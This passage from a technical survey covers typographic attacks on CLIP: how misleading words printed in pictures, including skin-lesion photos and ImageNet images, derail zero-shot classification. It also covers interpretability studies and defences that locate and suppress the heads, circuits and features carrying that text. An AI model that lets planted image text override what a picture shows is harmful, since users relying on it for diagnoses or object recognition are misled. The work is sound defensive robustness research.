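Hufe and colleagues repeated the experiment with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. They added misleading diagnoses to the pictures and selected heads again, this time using the ISIC2019 collection of benign and malignant lesions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Original model, no added text | Original model, misleading text | Heads off, no added text | Heads off, misleading text |
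|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 40.2 | 24.4 |

On ISIC2019, which has two classes, the misleading text lowered the original model's accuracy to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the heads recovered most of the lost accuracy there and on the Melanoma set, but less than a third of it on HAM10k, which has seven kinds of lesion. The results are little help in estimating how often writing causes wrong diagnoses in practice, because the researchers added the text themselves.

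On HAM10k, switching off the heads also raised accuracy by 4.5 points when the pictures had no added text, so these heads must have affected the diagnosis in some other way too.

### Finding lexical heads without class labels

Attention shows which patches a head takes information from, but not what information it takes. A head could attend to a sign and copy its colour rather than its text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the heads' outputs.

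The researchers trained a separate sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the layers. An encoder turns the head's output into features, 16 times as many as the output has entries. Only the 128 most active features in each layer are kept, and a shared decoder uses them to predict the sum of all the heads' outputs in that layer. Training uses ImageNet pictures without their labels. Each feature draws on a single head, so the researchers can describe a head by its features.

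Their first measure, the Clarity Score, is based on the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. If $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the CLIP embeddings of these pictures, scaled to length 1, then the score of feature $c$ is their average cosine similarity:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because its pictures may include a shampoo bottle, a book cover and a watermarked landscape. A head's score is the average of its features' scores. Liu and colleagues call a head lexical if its score is more than one standard deviation below its layer's average.

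The second measure, the normalised Text Attribution Score, uses pictures with a strip of text added along one side. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, and let $g_j$ be how strongly the vector copied from that token activates the feature. The head's total contribution to the feature is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. Let $s_j$ be the score from which the softmax computes $a_j$. Increasing $s_j$ slightly changes the contribution at the rate

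$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

This is positive if the token activates the feature more than the head's weighted average does. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive values and average them separately over the patches with text ($P_{\text{text}}$) and the other patches ($P_{\text{other}}$). The score is

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{P_{\text{text}}}{P_{\text{text}} + P_{\text{other}}}$$

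For example, averages of 0.03 on the text and 0.01 elsewhere give a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the feature depends equally on both.

They suppressed a lexical head by setting $\alpha = 1$, as in the test by Hufe and colleagues. The table shows object accuracy in percent, averaged over ViT-B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14. The last column is for ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing program had added wrong class names as neon signs, speech balloons, street signs and other kinds of text.

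| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Added signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| *Dyslexify*, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

Both scores identify useful heads. They clearly beat the rerun of *Dyslexify* except on PAINT, where Hufe and colleagues' published results average 72.2%. PAINT has only 110 pictures, so such differences amount to about one picture. Only the Clarity Score needs no labels, since Liu and colleagues set the other score's threshold on a small sample of pictures with added words.

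Switching off heads at random can also help. As a control, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each as large as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On pictures with added text, the average effect of the random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, but the best sets gained between 11.7 and 16.5 points. The Clarity Score's set gained more than the best random set for all five models, though by only 0.2 points for bigG. Random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average. A large gain is therefore weak evidence by itself that a head carries words, but better evidence if there is little damage elsewhere.

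### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

The Clarity Score's average loss of 1.0 point on ordinary pictures hides a loss of 3.3 points for bigG. To reduce this damage, Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads only when they seemed to be carrying text. They measured the length $\varphi(x)$ of the vector that a head adds to the class token for picture $x$. From ordinary pictures, they calculated its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The adaptive version suppresses the head only if

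$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

They chose the threshold $\theta$ for each model using pictures with added text. The average loss on ordinary pictures fell to 0.2 points, and bigG's loss fell to 0.4, but the models became somewhat easier to mislead. For instance, accuracy on Disentangling with the Clarity Score's heads was 76.8% instead of 82.4%.

This version does not distinguish misleading text from helpful text. If a head activates whenever a picture contains writing, the threshold will also remove the word "soup" from a can of soup.

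### What the scores detect

The Text Attribution Score seems to find heads that respond to the look of writing in general, so a high score does not show that a head can distinguish words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letters, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even blank or solid strips along the edge gave a ranking that predicted reasonably well which heads mattered, so some of its "lexical" heads may respond to borders too.

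Suppressing the heads gives better evidence that they carry particular words. In the original models, the printed word often determined which wrong answer they gave, but much less often once the heads were off. This does not show where the letters become a word or where the word is linked to an object, because the patches may already contain the word's meaning when a head copies from them.

The Clarity Score has a different problem, which comes from CLIP's own ability to read. If many pictures have the same word on them, CLIP gives them similar embeddings, so a feature that responds to writing can look as consistent as one that responds to Siamese cats. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding words from a list of five to the pictures used for scoring. They then compared the score's ranking of the heads with the effect of suppressing each head alone. With the added words, the rank correlation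 fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. When they instead measured similarity with DINOv2, which learned without captions, the correlations with the words added were 0.59 and 0.28.

### Random directions instead of a dictionary

The trained dictionary may not be necessary for finding these heads. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary's features with random directions in each head's output and computed the Text Attribution Score in nearly the same way. Finding the heads took 1,280 pictures and less than a minute for each model. Average accuracy on RTA-100 over the same five models was 71.7%, slightly higher than with the dictionary.

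It may seem odd that random directions work, since hardly any of them will match a meaningful feature. But in a head with outputs of $d$ entries, let $v_j$ be the vector copied from patch $j$ and $o$ the head's output. If a random direction has independent normal entries with variance $1/d$, the average positive attribution for that patch is

$$\frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

The score is therefore high, roughly, when the class token attends to the text patches and the vectors copied from them differ from the head's overall output. Computing it doesn't require knowing what any direction means. Liu and colleagues likewise found in their dictionary study that ranking heads by attribution without a dictionary worked at least as well as ranking them by the dictionary's Text Attribution Score. The dictionary is still needed for the Clarity Score, which depends on features that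 belong to a single head.

The study with random directions also shows how concentrated the effect is. These are the results for ViT-H/14 with different thresholds for calling a head lexical:

| Heads suppressed | Right object, RTA-100 | Written word chosen, RTA-100 | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 53.4 | 42.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 83.9 |
| 15 | 76.3 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| 24 | 75.9 | 14.0 | 83.2 |

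Suppressing four attention heads produces more than half of the gain in object accuracy that comes from suppressing 15, and suppressing another nine adds nothing. With all 24 suppressed, the model still chose the written word for 14% of the pictures.

### Pathways in earlier layers

All the heads described above are in the later layers, and both studies by Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traced the connections between heads and MLPs throughout OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. Two of these components are connected if the later one uses something the earlier one added to the token vectors.

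To find the connections that matter for a word, the researchers ran the model on pictures with the word and on the same pictures without it. They then replaced each connection's signal in turn with its value from the picture without the word. If this hardly changed the model's output for the class the word names, they dropped the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit. The researchers did this for 13 words that often misled the model.

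Instead of switching the circuit off completely, Żukowska and colleagues removed the part of its activity that the word adds. For each component and patch position, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the word, which gives a direction $v$. They then changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right) v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The table gives the results in percent, before and after this change.

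| Placement of the word | Written class chosen | Accuracy with the word | Accuracy without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The rates in the first column of results are low partly because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength where errors towards the written class fell by 90%. The other columns are more informative, and show that object recognition mostly recovered, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by a little over 1 point for the first two placements and about 7 points for words along the border.

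The method also worked when it changed only connections into the earlier layers, but changing random sets of connections of the same size did not have this effect. This result can fit with the late rise of the word probe, despite the apparent conflict, because the probe measures only the class token, while the circuit method also changes the patch vectors. A likely explanation is that the earlier layers combine strokes into letters or words within the patches, and later heads copy the result to the class token. Changing the patches early would then leave less for the later heads to copy.

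The evidence for this sequence is incomplete. Żukowska and colleagues computed the directions separately for known words and fixed placements, so a direction may reflect the look of a particular overlay as well as its word. There may also be more than one route. In the same study, the researchers repeated their search for the circuit that recognises a given object class, using different pictures, and found circuits that overlapped only partly. Of the connections found in either of two circuits, 60% to 80% were in both.

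### How separable reading is

The interventions show that reading is partly separate from recognising objects. A few attention heads in the late layers carry much of the influence of a word written in the image, and CLIP doesn't need them for most ordinary pictures. If every head handled words and objects equally, suppressing enough heads to stop the errors would also badly damage object recognition.

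But an attention head can serve several functions, and switching it off removes all of them. The losses on aircraft and for bigG, and the unexpected gain on skin lesions without added text, suggest that the selected heads also affect decisions unrelated to the misleading word. Tests on ordinary ImageNet pictures can miss such effects because most of those pictures can be classified without reading. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their interventions reduced the models' ability to read, but the word-recognition test by Hufe and colleagues suggests that the reduction can be large.

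The heads also matter less for assistants that receive the patch vectors. *Dyslexify* changes only the class token, so a language model connected to the patches would still receive the word, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. For such systems, Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch. They tested this in their dictionary study on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text. The table shows the number of correct answers to the 3,166 questions at the easiest level.

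| Assistant | Unchanged | Heads switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 1,605 | 1,636 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 2,349 | 2,416 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 2,022 | 2,019 |

The largest gain is about 2 percentage points. For Gemma, the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as well at the easy and medium levels. The method with random directions improved none of the seven assistants by more than 1.7 points on average. The gains are probably small because the language model can still read the word from the patches that show it.

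## Interpreting features that respond to both things and words

A unit inside CLIP may respond to dogs, to the written word "dog", or to both. Researchers can usually name a unit in an ImageNet classifier, which recognizes little text, after what they see in the pictures that activate it, but the pictures that activate a CLIP unit may have only a word in common.

### The Spider-Man neuron

In 2005, neuroscientists reported in *Nature* that single cells in the human brain responded to a particular person in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. One of these cells responded to the actress Halle Berry. Goh and colleagues, whose study appeared in the online journal *Distill*, found units in CLIP that respond in the same three ways, and called them multimodal neurons. They compared one of them, unit 244 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet called RN50-x4, with the brain cell and with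 a face unit in Inception:

| Picture | Brain cell | CLIP's "Spider-Man" unit | Inception's face unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces of people in general |
| Drawings | Sketches of her | Comics and spider symbols | No significant response |
| Writing | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and other words | No significant response |

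The researchers chose the Inception unit as an example and acknowledge that earlier networks may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers chose the printed class no more often than by chance, so any such neurons seem to have little influence on those classifiers' answers.

Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer to estimate how many of the model's units have a clear meaning. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense alone, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 6%. These percentages are based on human judgements of whether a unit makes sense, and they do not measure how many units respond to words.

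### Families of units

Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to describe a unit: pictures computed to activate it strongly, the dataset pictures that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text. They sorted the units into families, such as people, emotions, regions, brands, holidays, art styles and colours.

A single region unit can combine many kinds of cue. Region units respond to the names of countries and cities, to architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often to the right part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 units (2.5%) in RN50-x4, the five most activating words were all place names or related words, such as currencies. The researchers estimate that about 4% of units represent regions, including those that respond to words more loosely linked to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada.

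A unit's strongest responses can be a misleading guide to what it usually responds to. For one unit, which responded most to the word "Ghana", the researchers sorted more than 400 pictures into categories without seeing how strongly each activated it. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A name based only on the top pictures would miss these more common responses.

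CLIP also represents things that have no unit of their own. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI alignment research, noted in 2021 that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but that Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco unit and no obvious combination of units, such as "California" plus "city".

### Word vectors made from pictures

Goh and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder alone to make word vectors like those of Word2Vec. They printed a word $w$ as a picture, recorded the activations $V(w)$, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words:

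$$e(w) = V(w) - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{w'} V(w')$$

Without the subtraction, the network represents nearly all words similarly, because every picture shows black letters on a white background. The cosine similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" is then about 0.98, but this almost entirely reflects the shared format of the pictures. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52, the highest for any word that does not contain "terror". The researchers present this as evidence that CLIP has learned a prejudice.

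In CLIP's image encoder, the nearest neighbours of a word reflect both meaning and spelling. For "France", they include "French", "Francis", "Paris" and, a few places later, "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped. An older method that learned from typed text gives "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". For "Xbox", CLIP's encoder gives "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "PlayStation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox".

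Some arithmetic with these vectors also works. Subtracting "Man" from "King" and adding "Woman" can lead to "Queen", but the researchers had to leave out units that represent spelling, such as one that detects the ending "-ing". "King" ends in "-ing", so its vector would otherwise contain a part unrelated to royalty. The "-ing" unit's response depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce that ending.

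### Concepts joined by spelling

Some units respond to several concepts whose names look alike. Goh and colleagues found one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. A unit for angels also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The map doesn't spell "angel", so the association must have spread from the spelling of the name to the place.

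The researchers call these units conjoined and suggest several explanations. Early in training, CLIP may be unable to tell two similar words apart, and the link may remain after it learns to. Some of the words may still be hard to distinguish, for instance in very large type. Sharing units may also be an efficient way to store many concepts in a limited number of them. The researchers have not ruled out that some pairs are coincidences, which could occur because there are thousands of units and many possible overlaps between names.

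Similar groupings appear in the dictionaries that Liu and colleagues trained for single attention heads. The pictures that most activated one feature had little in common except similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

Other units combine concepts with no obvious connection. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how each unit affects the output through later attention heads. For each unit, this effect was significant for fewer than 2% of pictures, and a single unit often represented unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The researchers used descriptions of what the units represented to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, so the descriptions captured associations that affect CLIP's answers.

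### Naming a feature

Suppose the 20 pictures that most activate a feature include twelve dogs, five dog-food packages and three signs that read "Beware of the dog". Naming the feature "dog" would leave unclear whether it responds to the animal, the word or both. Even if all 20 pictures showed dogs, the feature could still be responding to text, because some of the dogs might have their breed or a caption printed beside them.

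Computing a picture that activates a feature doesn't settle whether the feature responds to the object, the word or both. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes pictures generated to match a typed word as closely as possible according to CLIP. For "peas", "corn" and "flower", the pictures showed both the object and the written word. This method matches the whole image embedding, but the same problem can arise when a program computes a picture for a single unit. If letters activate the unit, the program may draw letters, whether or not the unit also responds to the object.

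A better test is to vary the object and the word separately. One would show the feature a dog without text, the word "dog" without a dog, and pictures in which word and object conflict. These are the responses to expect from features of four simple kinds:

| What drives the feature | Dog, no text | Word "dog", no object | Chair with the word "dog" | Dog with the word "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
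| The animal | High | Low | Low | High |
| The word | Low | High | High | Low |
| Either one | High | High | High | High |
| Any writing | Low | High | High | High |

The conflict pictures alone would not be enough. Let $a(o,w)$ be the feature's average activation for object $o$ with word $w$, and suppose that the object contributes $A_o$ and the word contributes $B_w$. The difference between the two kinds of conflict picture is

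$$a(\text{dog},\text{"chair"}) - a(\text{chair},\text{"dog"}) = (A_{\text{dog}} - A_{\text{chair}}) - (B_{\text{dog}} - B_{\text{chair}})$$

This is the effect of the object minus the effect of the word. It is zero if the feature responds equally strongly to both, but also if it responds to neither. The feature's responses to pictures that show only the object or only the word distinguish these cases.

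When a picture shows an object labelled with its own name, we can't tell from that picture whether a feature is responding to the object or the word. The Alignment Newsletter reports a test by Stanislav Fort, who added handwritten labels with the correct class name to the CIFAR-10 pictures. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A feature that is active for a deer labelled "deer" in this test could be responding to either the animal or the label.

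The test also needs controls. A blank note of the same size, as in *SCAM*, shows whether the feature responds to the paper. Words with a similar spelling ("dig", "fog") and words with a related meaning ("puppy", "hound") show whether the feature responds to letters or to meaning. The pictures should include some that activate the feature only moderately, because of cases like the "Ghana" unit.

### When CLIP supplies the labels

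A network can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers often label them automatically. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a widely used method for doing this, which works on any vision network:

1. Take a set of pictures and a list of concept words. With CLIP, compute the image embedding $I_i$ of each picture and the text embedding $T_j$ of each word, and store the products $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$ in a table.
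2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record how strongly each one activates the chosen unit.
3. Label the unit with the word whose column in the table is most similar to the unit's activations.

CLIP's ability to read can distort the table in step 1. A white mug with "dog" printed on it has a high value for "dog", just as a photograph of a dog does. If a unit in an ImageNet classifier responds to white mugs, and many of the mugs in the picture set have dog slogans on them, the method could label the unit "dog", although the classifier cannot read. The label "dog" fits a unit inside CLIP equally well whether the unit responds to the animal or only to its written name.

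Nobody seems to have counted these mistakes, but how often they happen depends on how much text the pictures contain. The method is still in use, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied it to units in several vision transformers.

A unit's label can be checked independently with new pictures. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tested labels from CLIP-Dissect by comparing how often a unit was activated by pictures of the labelled concept and by other pictures. The study counted a unit as activated if it exceeded 80% of its maximum. The label "bathroom" passed, with 93% of bathroom pictures and 44% of the others activating its unit. The label "street" failed, because only 6% of street pictures activated its unit, compared with 50% of the others. The study confirmed eight labels in all. A label can fail this test for reasons unrelated to reading. The test also would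 not reveal that a unit responds to the word "bathroom" as well as to bathrooms, because pictures of bathrooms would still activate it.

### Which features affect the answer

A correct name still doesn't show whether a feature influences the model's answer. *From What to How* addresses this by studying whole layers with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

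$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. The study, led by Maximilian Dreyer, applied this to the class token after the last transformer layer in several CLIP models. The dictionary had 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any one picture.

To measure how much a feature contributes to the similarity $y$ between a picture and a text, Dreyer and his colleagues estimated how much $y$ would fall if they set that feature's activation to zero:

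$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A feature with an activation of 10 contributes nothing if small changes in it don't affect the similarity, while one with an activation of 2 contributes about 0.04 if the similarity rises by 0.02 per unit of activation. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers removed up to ten features per picture. Removing the features with the largest $R_j$ reduced the similarity to the correct class name more than removing the most active ones. In the two largest models, some highly active features contributed nothing to the similarity or even lowered it.

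In ViT-L/14, 17,455 features were active for at least 20 pictures. Automatic labelling gave them 5,363 different names, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions. Some features responded to captions in the picture, watermarks, car logos, or the letter O and the digit 0.

### Errors caused by names and by writing

Dreyer and his colleagues then looked for features that contribute to wrong answers. For each ImageNet class, they calculated how much each feature usually contributes to the similarity between the class name and real pictures of that class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They inspected the flagged features and sorted the errors into four groups.

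The researchers also tested whether better class descriptions help, by measuring the probability that a real picture of the class scores higher than a misleading one. The last column of the table gives the change in this probability, in percentage points, when they used both longer class names and sentences such as "an image of a …".

| Source of the error | Cases | Change with better descriptions |
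|---|---:|---:|
| Class name with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +15.1 |
| Compound name, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +5.5 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +11.7 |
| Misleading visual cue | 57 | −0.5 |

About two thirds of the cases come from the class name. Most of these can occur without writing in the picture, because the name is ambiguous. The counts depend on ImageNet's classes and on its pictures, which contain relatively little writing, so they do not show how common each error is elsewhere.

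Dreyer and his colleagues suggest that longer descriptions reduce errors caused by writing in the picture because their extra characters dilute the effect of a short word. Another possible reason is that "an image of a" makes the text embedding less like that of a bare printed word. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The study's automatic labels have the same weakness as CLIP-Dissect's. They come from MobileCLIP-S2, a small CLIP-type model, which averages the embeddings of a feature's most activating pictures and finds the closest class name. The researchers acknowledge that misleading cues or ambiguous language may affect it too. One of their search methods looks for features that matter to the answer but do not fit any expected label. This search could miss a feature that responds to the printed word "dog", because MobileCLIP-S2 may closely match the feature's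 pictures to the label "dog". The search for errors is less affected, because it flags features by their contributions and people then look at the pictures.

The researchers also checked one feature's name by changing the input. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of WhyLesionCLIP. One of the most influential features for "not melanoma" seemed to respond to a red tint. Changing the redness of the test pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if redness pushed the classifier toward "not melanoma". The same approach would work for a feature that seems to respond to a word.

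### Steering features

Researchers can also change a feature's activation directly, rather than changing the picture, and see how the answer changes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features, 64 times the number of entries (768) in the vectors it reconstructs.

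In one experiment, they set a single feature to a very high activation at every position in the picture. They then compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before ($P$) and after ($\tilde P$). The steerability of feature $f$ is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over a set of pictures $\mathcal{I}$:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

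If steering splits all the probability equally among $n$ words that had little probability before, $S_f$ is about $1/n$. Joseph and colleagues' threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to roughly ten words or fewer. Of the 12,000 features they tested in the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word, as a "dragon" feature did. A feature for "apache" spread it over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which suggests that "apache" here means the helicopter.

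Joseph and colleagues found that the autoencoder's features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the network's own units. They tested a quarter of each, which would be about 12,000 features but only 192 units. The units gave access to more words per item tested, so the autoencoder's advantage here comes from having more features.

Steering shows how a feature affects the output, but not what normally activates it. A "dragon" feature could respond to pictures of dragons, to the printed word or to both, and raising it would favour the typed word "dragon" in all three cases. The activations in this test were also far higher than usual, so some features may have behaved abnormally.

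Joseph and colleagues therefore used pictures to find the features that respond to writing. They printed misleading words on ImageNet-100 pictures and selected the last-layer features that were clearly more active with the words than without, along with features that had similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent before and after they set these features to zero.

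| Model | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Writing features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. The features evidently account for some of the influence of written words, though the gain on PAINT is only about four pictures. The selection compares pictures with and without text, so it also includes features that respond to any writing. It does not show which features represent the meaning of a particular word.

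The same method also helped with other misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is a misleading clue to gender. When Joseph and colleagues chose which blond-hair features to set to zero so as to improve both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to at most 81.1%. It reached 86.7% when they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Removing random features had hardly any effect, and removing the network's own units raised worst-group accuracy to at most 80.6%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, which would make the two gains only six and 16 pictures. Both gains are also the best results from several autoencoders and layers, so chance may account for part of them.

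### Does a model that answers "iPod" also represent the apple?

In the 2021 newsletter, Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, warned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. The model has to complete a phrase such as "an image of" with one name from a list, and the list doesn't include "an apple with a note on it". CLIP might "know" that the picture shows this but have no way to express it.

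The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this had already been demonstrated and cited examples in which more detailed descriptions led CLIP to the right answer. Shah agreed in a follow-up that better wording significantly reduces the errors and shows that CLIP does recognize what is in the image.

Later measurements support the claim about wording. Accuracy rose considerably when Cheng and colleagues added answer choices describing an object with a word written on it, and Lemesle and colleagues got a similar result. But whether this shows that CLIP can distinguish the object from the word depends on which descriptions one compares.

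Consider a simplified example in which the embeddings for "apple", "iPod" and "pear" are at right angles to each other. The picture's embedding points in the direction

$$0.6\,e_{\text{apple}} + 1.0\,e_{\text{iPod}}$$

Suppose also that the text encoder represents a description of two things as the sum of both, scaled to length 1. The cosine similarities are then:

| Description | Similarity |
|---|---:|
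| An apple | 0.51 |
| An iPod | 0.86 |
| A pear with a note that says iPod | 0.61 |
| An apple with a note that says iPod | 0.97 |
| An iPod with a note that says apple | 0.97 |

Given only the first two descriptions, the model classifies the image as "iPod". When the fourth is included, the model selects the right description, which scores higher than the one with the pear, so the embedding must contain information about the apple. But the last description scores equally high, so a model could pass the test with richer descriptions without representing which thing is the fruit and which is the word.

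Real embeddings are not simple sums, so CLIP may do better than this example. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It describes a probe trained on CLIP's embeddings to recover both single concepts and whole objects, which combine several concepts. With more training data, the probe recovered the single concepts, but its accuracy on objects stayed near zero. The result was the same for DINOv2. However, this is only one kind of probe, and its failure doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information.

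Information that a probe can recover from an image embedding may not affect the classifier's answer. A probe could detect the apple perfectly from a part of the embedding that is at right angles to all the class embeddings, but that part would never help a zero-shot classifier choose "apple". *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching pictures with texts, makes a related distinction between neurons that carry knowledge and neurons that read it out for matching.

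The classifier may therefore leave the apple out of its answer either because it doesn't use the information about the apple or because the evidence for the word is stronger. Experiments support the second explanation for many pictures. When Hufe, Liu, Joseph and their colleagues switched off heads or features that carry writing, the models named the right object more often. Switching these off adds no information about the object, so the classifier must already have had usable evidence for it. The models still got some pictures wrong, and for these either explanation remains possible.

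A written word can influence CLIP's image embedding much more than a conflicting colour does. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on 90 Stroop pictures, each showing a colour word in ink of a different colour. The image embedding was closer to the text embedding of the written word in 87 cases and to that of the ink colour in three. But the written word is also a reasonable description of such a picture, so this result does not show that CLIP failed to represent the ink colour.

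In a more demanding test of what CLIP represents, the model would match photographs of two scenes to just two descriptions: "an apple with a note that says iPod" and "an iPod with a note that says apple". Both descriptions name the same two things, so a model that only detects which concepts are present would do no better than chance.

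## Reducing the errors without losing the ability to read

A model that cannot read would resist most typographic attacks, but it would be useless for street signs, medicine labels and documents. Researchers have tried to reduce the errors at every stage, from choosing the training pictures to editing a picture just before it reaches the model. Most of the remedies weaken the influence of all writing, whether misleading or helpful.

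### Training without text in the pictures

CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat words in the picture, so the most direct remedy is to leave such pictures out of the training data. *Less is More* tested this on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the picture. Apple researchers trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on four versions of the data, with the same batch size and number of steps. They measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on copies with the name of an easily confused class printed on them.

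| Training pairs | Ordinary ImageNet | With misleading names |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3 | 45.8 |
| The 0.7 billion without text | 70.8 | 68.8 |

Misleading names lowered the accuracy of the model trained on all pairs by 33 points, but lowered that of the model trained without text by only 2. Training without text also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 points. With the larger ViT-L/14, this gain shrank to 0.3 points, but accuracy with misleading names still rose from 41.5% to 74.6%.

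Blurring the text helped much less than removing the pictures, possibly because text detectors miss some words. If a poster has ten words and the detector finds nine, blurring leaves the tenth legible, and training still rewards the model for reading it when the caption repeats it. Removing pictures avoids this because the whole poster is discarded if the detector finds even one word. *Less is More* does not test this explanation.

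The researchers acknowledge that their model may have lost the ability to read, and recommend using a separate text-recognition program. They did not measure the loss, but it is probably large, because the model that Lin and colleagues trained on 107 million pairs without text scored only about half as high as CLIP on pictures of single words.

### Keeping pictures that also show the object

Removing every picture with text also removes many useful ones, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand according to what in the picture matched the caption. They then compared their own filter, also called T-MARS, with an older one called text matching, which discards a pair if five consecutive characters in the picture also occur in the caption. The figures are percentages.

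| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The scene; no text in the picture | 46.7 | 99 | 67 |
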